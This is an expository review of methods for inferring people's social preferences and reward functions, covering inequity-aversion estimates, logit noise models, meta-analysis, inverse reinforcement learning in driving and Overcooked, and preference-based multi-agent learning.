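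The estimates cover 112 of the 136 participants. For the other 24, the individual fit gave at least one parameter above 2 or below −2, which suggests that they followed some other rule or chose almost at random. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of motives, but an agent would still meet people like them, who made up about one in six of this sample.

With noise of 7.19, a player has about an 80 percent chance of choosing the better of two plans when their utilities differ by 10 points. The chance is 53 percent for a difference of one point and 94 percent for 20. These differences are between complete plans, and each role counts for half of a plan. If two options at a decision in one role differ by 10 points, the plans differ by at most 5, and the chance of choosing the better option is at most about 67 percent. A designer who wants to model a person already in the responder's role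 would therefore have to at least double the 7.19.

For example, in the harshest ultimatum game, a player with the pooled parameters and average beliefs expects 55 percent of proposers to offer the even split and 72 percent of responders to accept the uneven one. If this player plans to offer the even split and refuse an uneven one, the expected payoff is 50 as proposer and 32 as responder, or 41 on average. Under this plan the two players' payoffs are always equal, and if both followed it, each would get 50. The utility is 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 50 = 41.9.

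| Plan | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Offer even split, accept uneven | 40.4 | 25% |
| Offer even split, refuse uneven | 41.9 | 31% |
| Offer uneven split, accept uneven | 40.6 | 26% |
| Offer uneven split, refuse uneven | 38.2 | 18% |

This person offers the even split 56 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent of participants who did so, but accepts the uneven split only 51 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent of participants. Envy explains only part of this gap. Accepting earns 5 points more than refusing, but only for someone who becomes the responder and receives the uneven offer, so it adds about one point to the value of the plan. With noise of 7.19, even a wholly selfish person would refuse 46 percent of the time. Real responders are much more consistent about small sums than the logit model allows, so the model is seriously flawed for predicting refusals.

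Across all 18 games, the pooled function assigns the plan a participant chose an average probability of about 30 percent (a geometric mean), compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Most of the remaining error probably comes from fitting one function to people whose preferences differ. The standard deviation of β across individuals was 0.38, more than twice its mean of 0.15.

One way to allow for such differences is to assume a few types of people, each with its own parameters. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type, so Van Leeuwen and Alger used expectation-maximisation. This method starts with guesses for each type's parameters and share of the population. It calculates how probable each person's choices would be under each type, then combines this with the shares to get the probability that the person belongs to each type. For example, if the types have shares of 62 and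 38 percent, and someone's choices are four times as probable under the larger type, the probability that they belong to that type is 87 percent. The method then refits each type, weighting everyone by these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

When the model is fitted with two types, about 62 percent of participants have a β of 0.35 and an α of 0.12. The remaining 38 percent have a β of 0.00, an α of 0.18 and less than half as much noise. κ is 0.10 for both. People in the larger group proposed the even split in 66 percent of ultimatum games and often shared in the trust game. Those in the smaller group proposed the uneven split 75 percent of the time and usually kept the money. An agent with the pooled β of 0.24 would resemble neither group. Adding a third type improved the fit a little, a fourth did not justify its extra parameters, and none of the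 types was purely selfish.

The estimate of β depends heavily on how people feel about risk. In the harshest ultimatum game, the uneven offer is a gamble between 85 and 10 points. If a proposer's utility is the logarithm of money, a 72 percent chance of 85 and a 28 percent chance of 10 is worth the same as a certain 47 points. This proposer would therefore prefer the even split, which gives a certain 50, even without feeling guilt. When Van Leeuwen and Alger assumed logarithmic utility for everyone, the pooled β fell from 0.24 to −0.01 and κ doubled to 0.20, while α hardly moved. This version also fitted the choices considerably better, and 83 percent of participants were risk-averse in a separate lottery task. So what appears as guilt in the headline estimates may be mostly risk aversion. If a designer built that guilt into an agent's goal, the agent would give up money even when there was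 no risk.

The parameters of the one-type and two-type models barely changed when the researchers gave each of the three games its own noise level. When they replaced people's stated beliefs with the true frequencies of each move, the fit got worse and the less generous type came out as spiteful, with a negative β. An analyst who hadn't asked for beliefs would have had to make an assumption like this about what people believed.

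### A trading agent from 2004

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues went through the whole process much earlier in *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), from recording choices to letting an agent act on the result. Their participants played Colored Trails, a game on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each player starts with four coloured tiles and must hand in a tile of the matching colour to step onto a square. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover tile, and loses 10 for each square between their final position and the goal. One player may propose a swap of tiles, which the other can accept or refuse but not counter. If the other refuses, both keep the tiles they had. This is much like an ultimatum game, except that there are many possible deals and no fixed sum to divide.

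Write g for what the responder gains from a swap compared with no deal, and h for what the proposer gains. The responder's utility in their model is a weighted sum of four features:

- the responder's own gain, g
- the joint gain, g + h
- the responder's lead over the proposer in final score
- the responder's lead in gains, g − h

A utility u of zero means indifference, and the chance of acceptance is 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This is the logit formula for two options, with the scale of the noise absorbed into the weights.

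Gal and colleagues assumed that responders come in types. One function for everyone would fit few people well, and a separate function for each person would require many games with that person before the agent could use it. They collected 192 games in which 32 people played each other, each from a new starting position. They then used expectation-maximisation to fit models with one, two and three types. The refitting step shifted each type's weights slightly towards the recorded answers, and more strongly for games that the type probably explained. They treated each game as independent, so one person could count as different types in different games. When they allowed three types, the third accounted for almost none of the games, so they used two.

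The two types had shares of 36 and 63 percent. Both put a weight of about 3 on their own gain and about 5 on the joint gain. The smaller type also cared about its lead in final score, and the larger one about its lead in gains. These descriptions are less certain than the predictions, because the joint gain and the lead in gains add up to exactly twice the own gain. Before rescaling, a designer could therefore shift weight between these three features without changing any utility, much as with the linear forms that combine altruism, envy and guilt. Gal and colleagues did rescale the features, which partly removes this ambiguity, but not for any psychological reason.

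Their agent then played the proposer. For every possible swap, it calculated its expected score by weighting its score after the swap by the chance of acceptance and its score without a deal by the chance of refusal, then averaging over the two types. It proposed the swap with the highest expected score.

Ten new people took part in the test. In each of 21 games, responders faced four proposers with identical boards and tiles: the agent, a human, and two programs based on game theory. One program, the equilibrium player, proposed the deal that was best for itself among those that left the responder no worse off. The other, the Nash bargaining player, chose the deal that maximised the product of the two players' utilities, and made no offer if no deal helped both. The researchers led participants to believe they were always playing a human.

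| Proposer | Total points | Accepted | Refused | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the fitted function | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Humans | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining player | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium player | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The agent earned 18 percent more than the human proposers and 37 percent more than the equilibrium player. With 21 games and ten people, its lead over the humans is only weakly significant (p < 0.1). The evidence for its lead over the equilibrium player is somewhat stronger (p < 0.05).

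One board shows where the agent's advantage came from. Without a deal, the proposer would have had 75 points and the responder 150. The equilibrium player proposed a swap that would have given itself 180 and the responder 155, and the responder refused. The agent and the human proposer both offered a swap that gave each side 170, which the responder accepted, so the agent finished with 95 more points than the equilibrium player.

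On another board, the agent was the proposer and had 45 points, while the responder had 170. The agent asked for a swap that would raise its own score to 70 and lower the responder's to 150, and the responder agreed. Only one game in the training data contained such a favour, but the agent asked for one four times in the test. It always asked someone with a much higher score, and people agreed every time.

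The agent had no reason to grant such a favour itself. The social weights only described the people it played against, and Gal and colleagues say it was meant to maximise its own score by exploiting this model of the responder. They reported the proposers' earnings but not the responders', so it isn't clear how people fared against the agent. They suggest that people would find it fairly reasonable, since its offer matched the human proposer's in four of 21 games, compared with two for the Nash bargaining player and none for the equilibrium player. But four is a small share of the games, and they didn't ask anyone whether the agent seemed reasonable.

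### What forty articles add up to

A designer who can't run an experiment may want to take the parameters from published work. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for similarity between estimates from the same study. The mean α was 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the mean β was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). An earlier version of Van Leeuwen and Alger's study supplied 21 of the 145 values of α.

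For the ultimatum game, the interval for α implies an acceptance threshold of 19 to 28 percent of the money. This range understates the uncertainty, because the interval is for the mean of all studies, and the studies differ greatly. Sampling error accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in either parameter. The rest reflects real differences within and between studies. The unweighted median of α is 0.12, and 57 of the 145 values are zero or negative.

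Some of the spread has a known source. The table gives the average values of α implied by Nunnari and Pozzi's regressions, with the acceptance threshold that follows from each.

| Source of the estimates | α | β | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.47 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Individual decisions | 0.24 | 0.37 | 16% |
| Northern Europe | 0.60 | 0.28 | 27% |
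| Southern Europe | 0.27 | 0.48 | 17% |
| United States | 0.44 | 0.28 | 23% |

In strategic games, such as the ultimatum game or the prisoner's dilemma, the other player also acts, whereas in individual decisions one person picks an allocation. α is probably higher in games because it also reflects resentment at how the other player behaved. This makes the estimates from games more useful for an agent that bargains with people, since resentment is part of why people refuse offers. The estimates from individual decisions are better suited to a rule for dividing things among people who haven't wronged each other. The regional differences are less reliable, and the one in α between Northern and Southern Europe is only marginally significant. There was no detectable difference between students and other adults, or between online and laboratory experiments.

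Every average β is below the 0.5 needed for an even split in a dictator game, yet many dictators give half. As with the two types in Tilburg, some people have a β high enough to share, which the mean doesn't show.

Nunnari and Pozzi also looked for signs that researchers or journals had withheld unwelcome results. Imprecise estimates of α tended to be high, and a small cluster of results fell just past the usual threshold for significance. They did not consider this compelling evidence of bias, partly because some experiments cannot produce negative values. Their correction for possible bias lowers α to 0.34 and raises β to about 0.40, which reverses the order that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. A designer should probably not assume that envy is stronger than guilt.

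Earlier in 2022, Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* found a mean α of 0.426 across 85 estimates from 26 articles, so the larger collection changed the mean very little. The larger version may still be a working paper, since EconPapers' *Details about Salvatore Nunnari*, a publication list from June 2025, shows no journal article for it.

### When the model of noise is wrong

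The standard logit model assumes that noise is equally strong in every choice and that an option's utility does not depend on which other options are available. If either assumption is false, errors in people's choices can be fitted as preferences.

Suppose a wholly selfish person can keep ten dollars or split them evenly with someone else, and picks the wrong option 5 percent of the time. Under the inequity aversion formula, the difference in utility between keeping and splitting is (10 − 10β) − 5 = 5 − 10β. An analyst who assumes that λ is 1 will infer from the 95 percent rate of keeping that this difference is 2.94 and β is about 0.21, even though the person feels no guilt. A β of zero with noise (1/λ) of 1.7 would fit the choices equally well. Collecting more of the same choices won't make the errors cancel out, because someone who wants to keep everything can only err toward generosity.

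Doubling the stakes wouldn't help either, because it doubles the gap under both explanations, but changing the price of sharing would. If the alternative to keeping ten dollars is nine dollars for each person, the noisy selfish person still keeps the ten 64 percent of the time, while the guilty one keeps it only 26 percent of the time.

A different problem is that people's choices can depend on which other options are offered. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris. Now add a trip to London without the coffee, which is plainly worse than the London trip with it. In experiments of this kind, such a decoy can raise the share of people who choose the option that beats it, here from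 30 to perhaps 40 percent. Under the logit model, a new option can only take people away from the existing ones, and takes the same proportion from each. If 40 percent now choose London with coffee, 55 percent Paris and 5 percent the decoy, the estimated gap in utility between Paris and London with coffee will be less than half what it was, although neither trip has changed.

De Peuter and colleagues assume instead that people have stable utilities but perceive them imprecisely, and so also rely on rough comparisons of the options' attributes, such as which is cheaper. A decoy then changes the choice by adding a comparison that favours one of the other options. They tested the idea on data in which people had judged which of two voting districts was more compact. They fitted several models to these judgements and compared the resulting utilities with rankings of districts that small groups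 of participants had made separately. On a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.162 and the model with imprecise perception scored 0.622.

The two models differed far less in how well they predicted new judgements, with the new one reducing the prediction error by under 2 percent. A third model, in which the attribute weights depend on the options offered, predicted the judgements better than either, but its agreement with the rankings was only 0.286. So a designer who wants to find out what people value can't choose a noise model by predictive accuracy alone. However, there were only six sets of rankings, and the new model needed prior assumptions about its noise to reach its score.

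*DeepHalo* (2026) uses a more flexible model, a neural network in which the other options can influence each option's utility. The network separates these influences by how many options interact, so an analyst can limit or inspect them. When the options have no recorded features, it can approximate any pattern of choices that depends on context. This is useful for an agent's model of people, but when setting the agent's own goal, someone still has to decide which influences reflect what a person wants and which, like the decoy's, do not.

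Noise also varies in strength. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers. The usual model has a fixed "rationality parameter", equivalent to 1/λ, and treats every departure from a person's true preferences as random. The paper proposes lowering this parameter, which means assuming more noise, for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely. This reduces their influence on the fit if other data bear on the same utilities. Without such data, lowering the parameter can backfire. If people keep making the same biased choice despite the high assumed noise, the fit will show an even stronger preference for it.

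The noise in people's answers can also depend on how the question is asked. Economists have long noticed that people seem more cautious when choosing between two gambles than when stating what each is worth, and some have concluded that people have no stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the safer gamble, and everyone answers in line with their preference 90 percent of the time when choosing but only 60 percent when stating values. People then favor the safer gamble in 66 percent of choices and 54 percent of valuations, even though their preferences are the same in both tasks.

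Across 747 experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of the results were statistically compatible with stable preferences, even under their strictest assumptions. They could run a more powerful test on data that linked the choices and valuations of the same individuals. Assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of 84 groups of observations. But choices appeared more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groups, and less cautious in the rest. The researchers stress that a rejection might also mean the assumptions about noise are wrong. The same caveat may apply to the finding that responders are stricter when they name their lowest acceptable offer in advance, since naming an amount is a kind of valuation.

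Response times can help separate weak preferences from noise. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so a faster choice suggests a larger gap in utility. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes theoretical work showing that choices together with response times can reveal which option a person prefers under weaker assumptions about noise than choices alone require. Recording the times in a computer experiment takes almost no extra effort, but the analyst has to allow for people who are slow because they are reading carefully or have stopped paying attention.

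## Learning reward functions from demonstrations and comparisons of longer interactions

A responder in the ultimatum game makes one choice, and the experimenter has fixed the payoff for each answer in advance. Longer interactions are harder to analyse. In the video game Overcooked, which researchers often use as a test, two cooks each make dozens of small moves as they try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. A step to the left has no payoff of its own, and it may be meant to help the other cook or may just be the shortest way to the stove. A designer who wants to know how much the cooks care about each other has no list of payoffs to put into a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's.

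Researchers usually describe such an interaction as a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state s, such as the positions of the cooks, onions and pots. All agents act, and the state and their actions a determine how likely each next state is. Agent i has a reward function rᵢ(s, a) and tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The designer can see the states and actions but must infer the rewards from demonstrations (recordings of people playing) or from people's comparisons of recorded episodes.

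### Working backwards from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. With several agents, it works roughly like this:

1. Record the states and everyone's actions.
2. Give each agent a provisional reward function, such as a weighted sum of features like "the other cook has an onion", or a neural network that takes those features as input.
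3. Work out how agents with these rewards would behave, given how the others behave.
4. Compare this with the recordings and adjust the rewards to bring the two closer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the match stops improving.

Step 3 requires a model of choice, usually a logit model based on expected future reward. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ is the noise level and Q is the total reward the agent can expect after that action. Each agent's Q depends on what the others will do, so the computer has to solve for all the policies together. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, a noisy version of the Nash equilibrium in which agents take better actions more often but don't always take the best one.

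In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version, the adjustment in step 4 is the difference between how often people visited a state and how often the simulated agents did. Suppose an onion lies on the counter between the two kitchens 8 percent of the time in the recordings and 3 percent of the time in the simulation. The computer raises the reward for that state, and the simulated cooks leave onions there more often in the next round.

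Solving for an equilibrium after every adjustment is slow. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) avoid this by first estimating the policies directly from the recorded actions. They then look for rewards under which each agent's estimated policy is close to the logit response to the other agents' policies.

### Drivers on a highway

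The best-known early application to social preferences was in self-driving cars. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, treated merging and left turns as social dilemmas, since a purely selfish driver would never brake to let someone in. They gave each driver the utility

g₁ = cos(φ)·r₁ + sin(φ)·r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the driver's own reward and the other driver's, and φ is the driver's social value orientation as an angle, with 0 degrees for a selfish driver and about −45 for a competitive one.

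They first used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much drivers care about things such as comfort, delay and distance to other cars. To estimate a particular driver's angle, they calculated the path the driver would take at each of several angles if all drivers responded optimally to one another, and chose the angle whose path was closest to the real one. The car could update this estimate while driving. They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101.

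| How the model treats drivers | Squared error in predicted position |
|---|---|
| Each car on its own | 1.000 |
| Interacting and selfish | 0.947 |
| Interacting, best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Interacting, angle estimated while driving | 0.753 |

The 25 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to a model without interaction. Compared with a model of selfish interacting drivers, the error fell by about 20 percent. Roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from allowing a fixed angle other than zero, and the rest came from updating the angle.

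Merging drivers appeared more competitive than the others. This may have little to do with their character, since someone whose lane is ending has to push in somewhere. If the learned reward understates how bad it is to miss the merge, the fitted angle will shift toward competitiveness to compensate. Similarly, a model of a bargaining game can attribute envious behavior to spite.

Other researchers soon took up the idea. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists several applications of social value orientation to driving, and *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) uses it as a hidden parameter of each driver near a highway on-ramp. But some researchers doubted the underlying assumption that drivers are rational maximisers. *A human factors approach to validating driver models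 for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) set out to validate a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning, because nobody had validated this increasingly popular type of model.

*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* gives an example of what such models can miss. Two cars approach a merge point at their preferred speeds and would pass with a gap of 0.2 metres. A driver who only wants to keep their speed and avoid a crash has no reason to adjust, but real drivers widen the gap. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, dropped the assumption that drivers are rational and modelled them as perceiving risk and communicating with each other.

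One could also still assume that the driver is rational and add a reward for keeping a distance. With enough such additions, a reward function can explain any behaviour, which is the main difficulty with inferring rewards from demonstrations.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything a perfectly rational agent might do. The logit model rules this out, because an agent with no preferences would choose at random, but other ambiguities remain. Take any function φ that gives a number to each state (not the angle from the driving study), and change the reward to

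rᵢ(s, a) + γ·E[φ(next state)] − φ(s).

This is like paying a cook for picking up an onion and taking the money back when the cook puts it down. The payments cancel out over time, so the behaviour stays the same and nobody can tell from recordings of it whether the extra term is there. The term becomes a problem when the designer uses the reward somewhere else, because the expected next state depends on what the partner does. With a different partner, the term may no longer cancel out, and the agent may behave oddly.

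Concern for others adds to the ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agent i acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + v/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ,

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, the sum covers the other agents in the group, and v is its altruism, which is negative for a hostile agent. Someone who keeps passing onions to a partner may want the partner to do well, or may simply like passing onions. We could find out by giving this cook a partner who has no use for onions.

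Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. If each agent plays in two groups that behave differently enough, the data determine v exactly and rᵢ up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form these groups. The proof assumes that agents know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. People return favours in most bargaining experiments, which violates the second assumption.

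In simulated three-player games, the best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from one, where random guessing scores 1. Another method did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), so data from a single group can sometimes give a good estimate. But that method assumes that players follow the logit model, and the simulated players followed it exactly.

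The researchers also tested their method in a simulated kitchen with three mildly hostile chefs, two of whom worked at a time. They used recordings of the chefs to infer what each one wanted, then built an artificial partner whose altruism they could set to any level. With their method, raising the partner's altruism helped the chef, as expected. With an older algorithm, which had seen only one pair of chefs, raising it did not help and sometimes did harm, because the algorithm had wrongly inferred what the chef wanted.

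Other recent work derives similar conditions for competitive games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows when the observed equilibrium determines the rewards, and otherwise recovers the whole set of rewards that fit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also estimates how rational the players are. To do this, it fixes the overall size of the reward weights, because doubling both the players' rewards and the noise in their choices leaves behaviour unchanged. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for one representative set of rewards that fits the recordings, without claiming it is the true one. *DIML* (2026) instead tries to learn the shared rules that turn everyone's actions into payoffs.

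### Preferences and mistakes

All these results depend on a model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without one. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a "planner" p that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We observe only the result, the policy p(R). Even if we know the policy perfectly, at least three absurd pairs explain it:

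- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover those situations too. This problem is worse than the ambiguity about cooks and their partners, because observing a cook with a second partner can resolve that ambiguity.

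When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this doesn't identify the right pair of planner and reward, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The absurd pairs take little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Any realistic pair is also about as simple as one with the opposite reward and a planner that minimises reward instead of maximising it. Someone who helps a partner could be a kind person acting sensibly or a malicious person who consistently does the opposite of what would serve their goals.

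People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they make. They call these "normative assumptions", and a designer has to supply them because they can't be inferred from the behaviour. The logit model is one such assumption. In the earlier example of a selfish person who sometimes gives money away by mistake, we could tell guilt from noise by varying the price of sharing, but only because we had assumed that people make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones.

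So a designer should state the assumption and, where possible, check it another way, for example by asking a cook who did not respond to a call for help whether they noticed it.

### Comparing recorded episodes

Demonstrations are of limited use when people are bad at a task or can't do it at all, such as coordinating a fleet of robots. People may still be able to watch two recordings of the task and say which went better. With several agents, an evaluator can make this comparison separately for each one.

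Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole episodes. For an episode τ, let Rᵢ(τ) be the sum of agent i's rewards over all its steps. The probability that the evaluator prefers τ to another episode τ′ on behalf of agent i is

P(τ over τ′) = exp(Rᵢ(τ)) / (exp(Rᵢ(τ)) + exp(Rᵢ(τ′))).

If the totals are 3 and 2, this is 73 percent. For each comparison k, let yᵢₖ be 1 if the evaluator preferred τₖ and −1 if they preferred τ′ₖ. The log-likelihood of agent i's reward function is then

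Σₖ log( 1 / (1 + exp(−yᵢₖ·(Rᵢ(τₖ) − Rᵢ(τ′ₖ)))) ).

The computer adjusts rᵢ, usually a neural network, to maximize this. It does the same for every agent, so each agent gets its own reward function.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, build this into a training loop. The agents first act with their current policies. At intervals, the algorithm draws pairs of short segments from the recordings and shows them to a separate "teacher" for each agent. It refits the agents' reward functions to the teachers' answers, adds the rewards together, and trains all the agents to maximise the total. Because the comparisons continue during training, they cover behaviour the agents have newly learned.

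A comparison of whole episodes doesn't show which step made the difference. Putting the entire reward on the last step gives the comparisons the same likelihood as spreading it evenly across the steps, but makes it much harder for an agent to learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next. In their tests, removing the penalty lowered scores in two of four games and raised them slightly in the other two.

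Mu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, each learned reward matches the teacher's except for its scale and an added constant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher who answers more erratically produces a learned reward with a smaller scale, so that teacher's agent counts for less when the rewards are added together.

Their method also assumes that whenever a teacher prefers a change in one agent's behaviour, the change improves the result for the whole team. This assumption is reasonable for stations on a production line, one of their test cases, but it fails in the public goods game unless the teachers already judge by the group's interest.

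### What happens when one agent deviates

Suppose two cooks always pass each other ingredients, and we have thousands of recordings of them doing it. We can't tell from the recordings whether this is an equilibrium, because they never show what a cook would gain by stopping. The same recordings could have come from a game in which a cook would do better by stopping or from one in which she wouldn't.

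Earlier work had shown that, for a single agent, comparisons covering the best policy are enough to learn it. Zhang and colleagues proved that with several agents, comparisons covering only the equilibrium are not enough to find even an approximate equilibrium. They also proved that the comparisons are sufficient if they also cover every case in which one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs. The data needn't cover several agents deviating at once, which keeps the requirement manageable.

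They tested this with recordings of trained agents. In Overcooked, the composition of the data made an enormous difference.

| Recordings used | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal parts expert teams, experts with one weaker member, weak teams and random play | 239 |
| Half expert teams, a quarter experts with one weaker member, a quarter random play | 222 |
| Three-quarters expert teams, a quarter random play | 35 |
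| Expert teams only | 3 |

The other games gave weaker support. In one, all four mixtures did equally well. In another, adding random play to the expert recordings was enough, and in a chasing game the share of expert play mattered more than variety. The theorem is about how much any agent could gain by deviating, but the scores measure how well the team did. The agents in Overcooked scored zero unless the researchers penalised them for straying from the recorded actions, so their performance can't be credited to the learned reward alone.

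Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, examined what happens if someone tampers with a fraction ε of the comparisons. When the data cover all kinds of behaviour, the guaranteed limit on what agents could gain by deviating grows roughly in proportion to ε. When the data cover only the minimum, which is the equilibrium and deviations by one agent, the limit grows with the square root of ε, so there is less protection against bad answers. If 1 percent of the answers are bad, the two limits are 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying by constants.

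Experimenters should record what happens when one participant departs from the usual behaviour and the others don't. A programmed partner is a convenient way to arrange this.

### Human data and simulated data

None of the three comparison methods tested in simulated games used human judgements. Zhang and colleagues generated the comparison results from the games' own scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Mu and colleagues used scripts that compared measures such as distance to a target and collisions. Their agents came close to agents trained on the true reward, but the method required 300 comparisons per agent in each round. At ten seconds per comparison, one round for three agents would take a human evaluator two and a half hours.

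*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) studies agents that harvest apples from a shared tree and can ruin it by taking too many. The researchers ranked episodes by a formula that measures how well consumption, equality and the supply of apples hold up after a disruption. They then learned a reward from the ranking. Agents that combined this reward with their individual one exhausted the tree less often. The method is useful for turning a group goal into step-by-step rewards, but the values in the learned reward come from the researchers' formula.

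Simulated answers can test whether an algorithm recovers a reward the researchers already know, but not how well it works with evaluators who miss things, get tired or disagree about what makes a good episode. Villin and Dimitrakakis's demonstrations were also simulated, so most of the human evidence here comes from the driving study and a recent experiment with a cooking game.

### A cooking game with 300 people

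In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 adults in the United States play a version of Overcooked with two separate kitchens. Each player scored 10 points per soup, and each soup took three onions. The left cook had onions close to the stove, while the right cook had to walk much further for them. The left cook could place an onion on a "bridge" for the other, which took time and so lowered the left cook's own score. The right cook was a program, though participants didn't know this, and it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Participants received a flat $2, so generosity cost them no money.

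The sample consisted of 190 people who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. The researchers expected more sharing from the Latino participants because earlier studies had described Latinos as more collectivist. In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup, compared with 0.14 for White participants (p < 0.001).

Everyone then played a round in the right-hand kitchen, where the program on the left helped a random half of them. They returned to the left for a third round, and those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others didn't. So people's altruism in this game depended on whether they had just received help, which a single fixed weight can't represent. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant in the third round.

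The difference may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78 percent of the White participants and 52 percent of the Latino ones, and the researchers mention gender and political leaning as possible influences on sharing.

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 short traces, each running from picking up an onion to putting it on the bridge or in the pot. They applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to each group's traces, using a neural network that took 18 numbers describing the kitchen as input. They fitted a reward only for the left cook. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino model and 0.08 in the White model.

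The ratio between these rewards is more than three to one, while the ratio in sharing was 1.7 to one. This isn't necessarily an error, since the models had other features that could encourage sharing, such as an onion lying on the bridge. But it means we can't read the learned rewards as a direct measure of how much more generous one group is than the other.

Of the 2,958 traces, 476 ended at the bridge and 2,482 at the pot. At three onions per soup, that is at least 0.58 shared onions per soup, far above either group's average. The averages may leave out people who shared many onions but delivered no soup, or the unit may be onions shared per onion cooked, which would give 0.19.

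Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards would transfer to new situations. They first changed the kitchen layout in six ways that made sharing easier or harder. In all six layouts, the learned reward for sharing relative to cooking was higher for the Latino model.

The second test used a different game, in which an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each step. Both agents had random expenses averaging 1.2 units per step. The donor's salary averaged about the same, but the poorer agent's was far too low to cover its expenses. The researchers matched "the other cook has an onion" by hand to "the other agent has money" and reused the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The Latino model donated more often.

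Neither test involved new human choices. An agent that puts more weight on another's welfare will normally donate more, so the result mainly confirms that the weights work as labeled. Testing whether the preferences themselves transfer would require observing how Latino and White participants behave in the donation game. The researchers propose this experiment and say that a mismatch would mean the agent is culturally misaligned. They also mention Maasai men in East Africa, who play the trust game differently when the experimenter describes it as a local gift-giving tradition.

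### How well an average describes a person

The standard deviation of sharing was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, two to three times the difference between the averages. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical. The real distributions must be lopsided, because sharing can't be negative and each group's standard deviation exceeds its average. Many people probably shared little or nothing, while a few shared a lot.

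The test statistic implies that group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing. Predicting each person's sharing from their group's average, instead of from one average for everyone, would therefore reduce the squared error by only about 4 percent. Some of the remaining variation is chance, since the average player moved only about ten onions in the first round. People's lasting tendencies therefore differ less than the standard deviations suggest, but estimating how much less would require more rounds per person.

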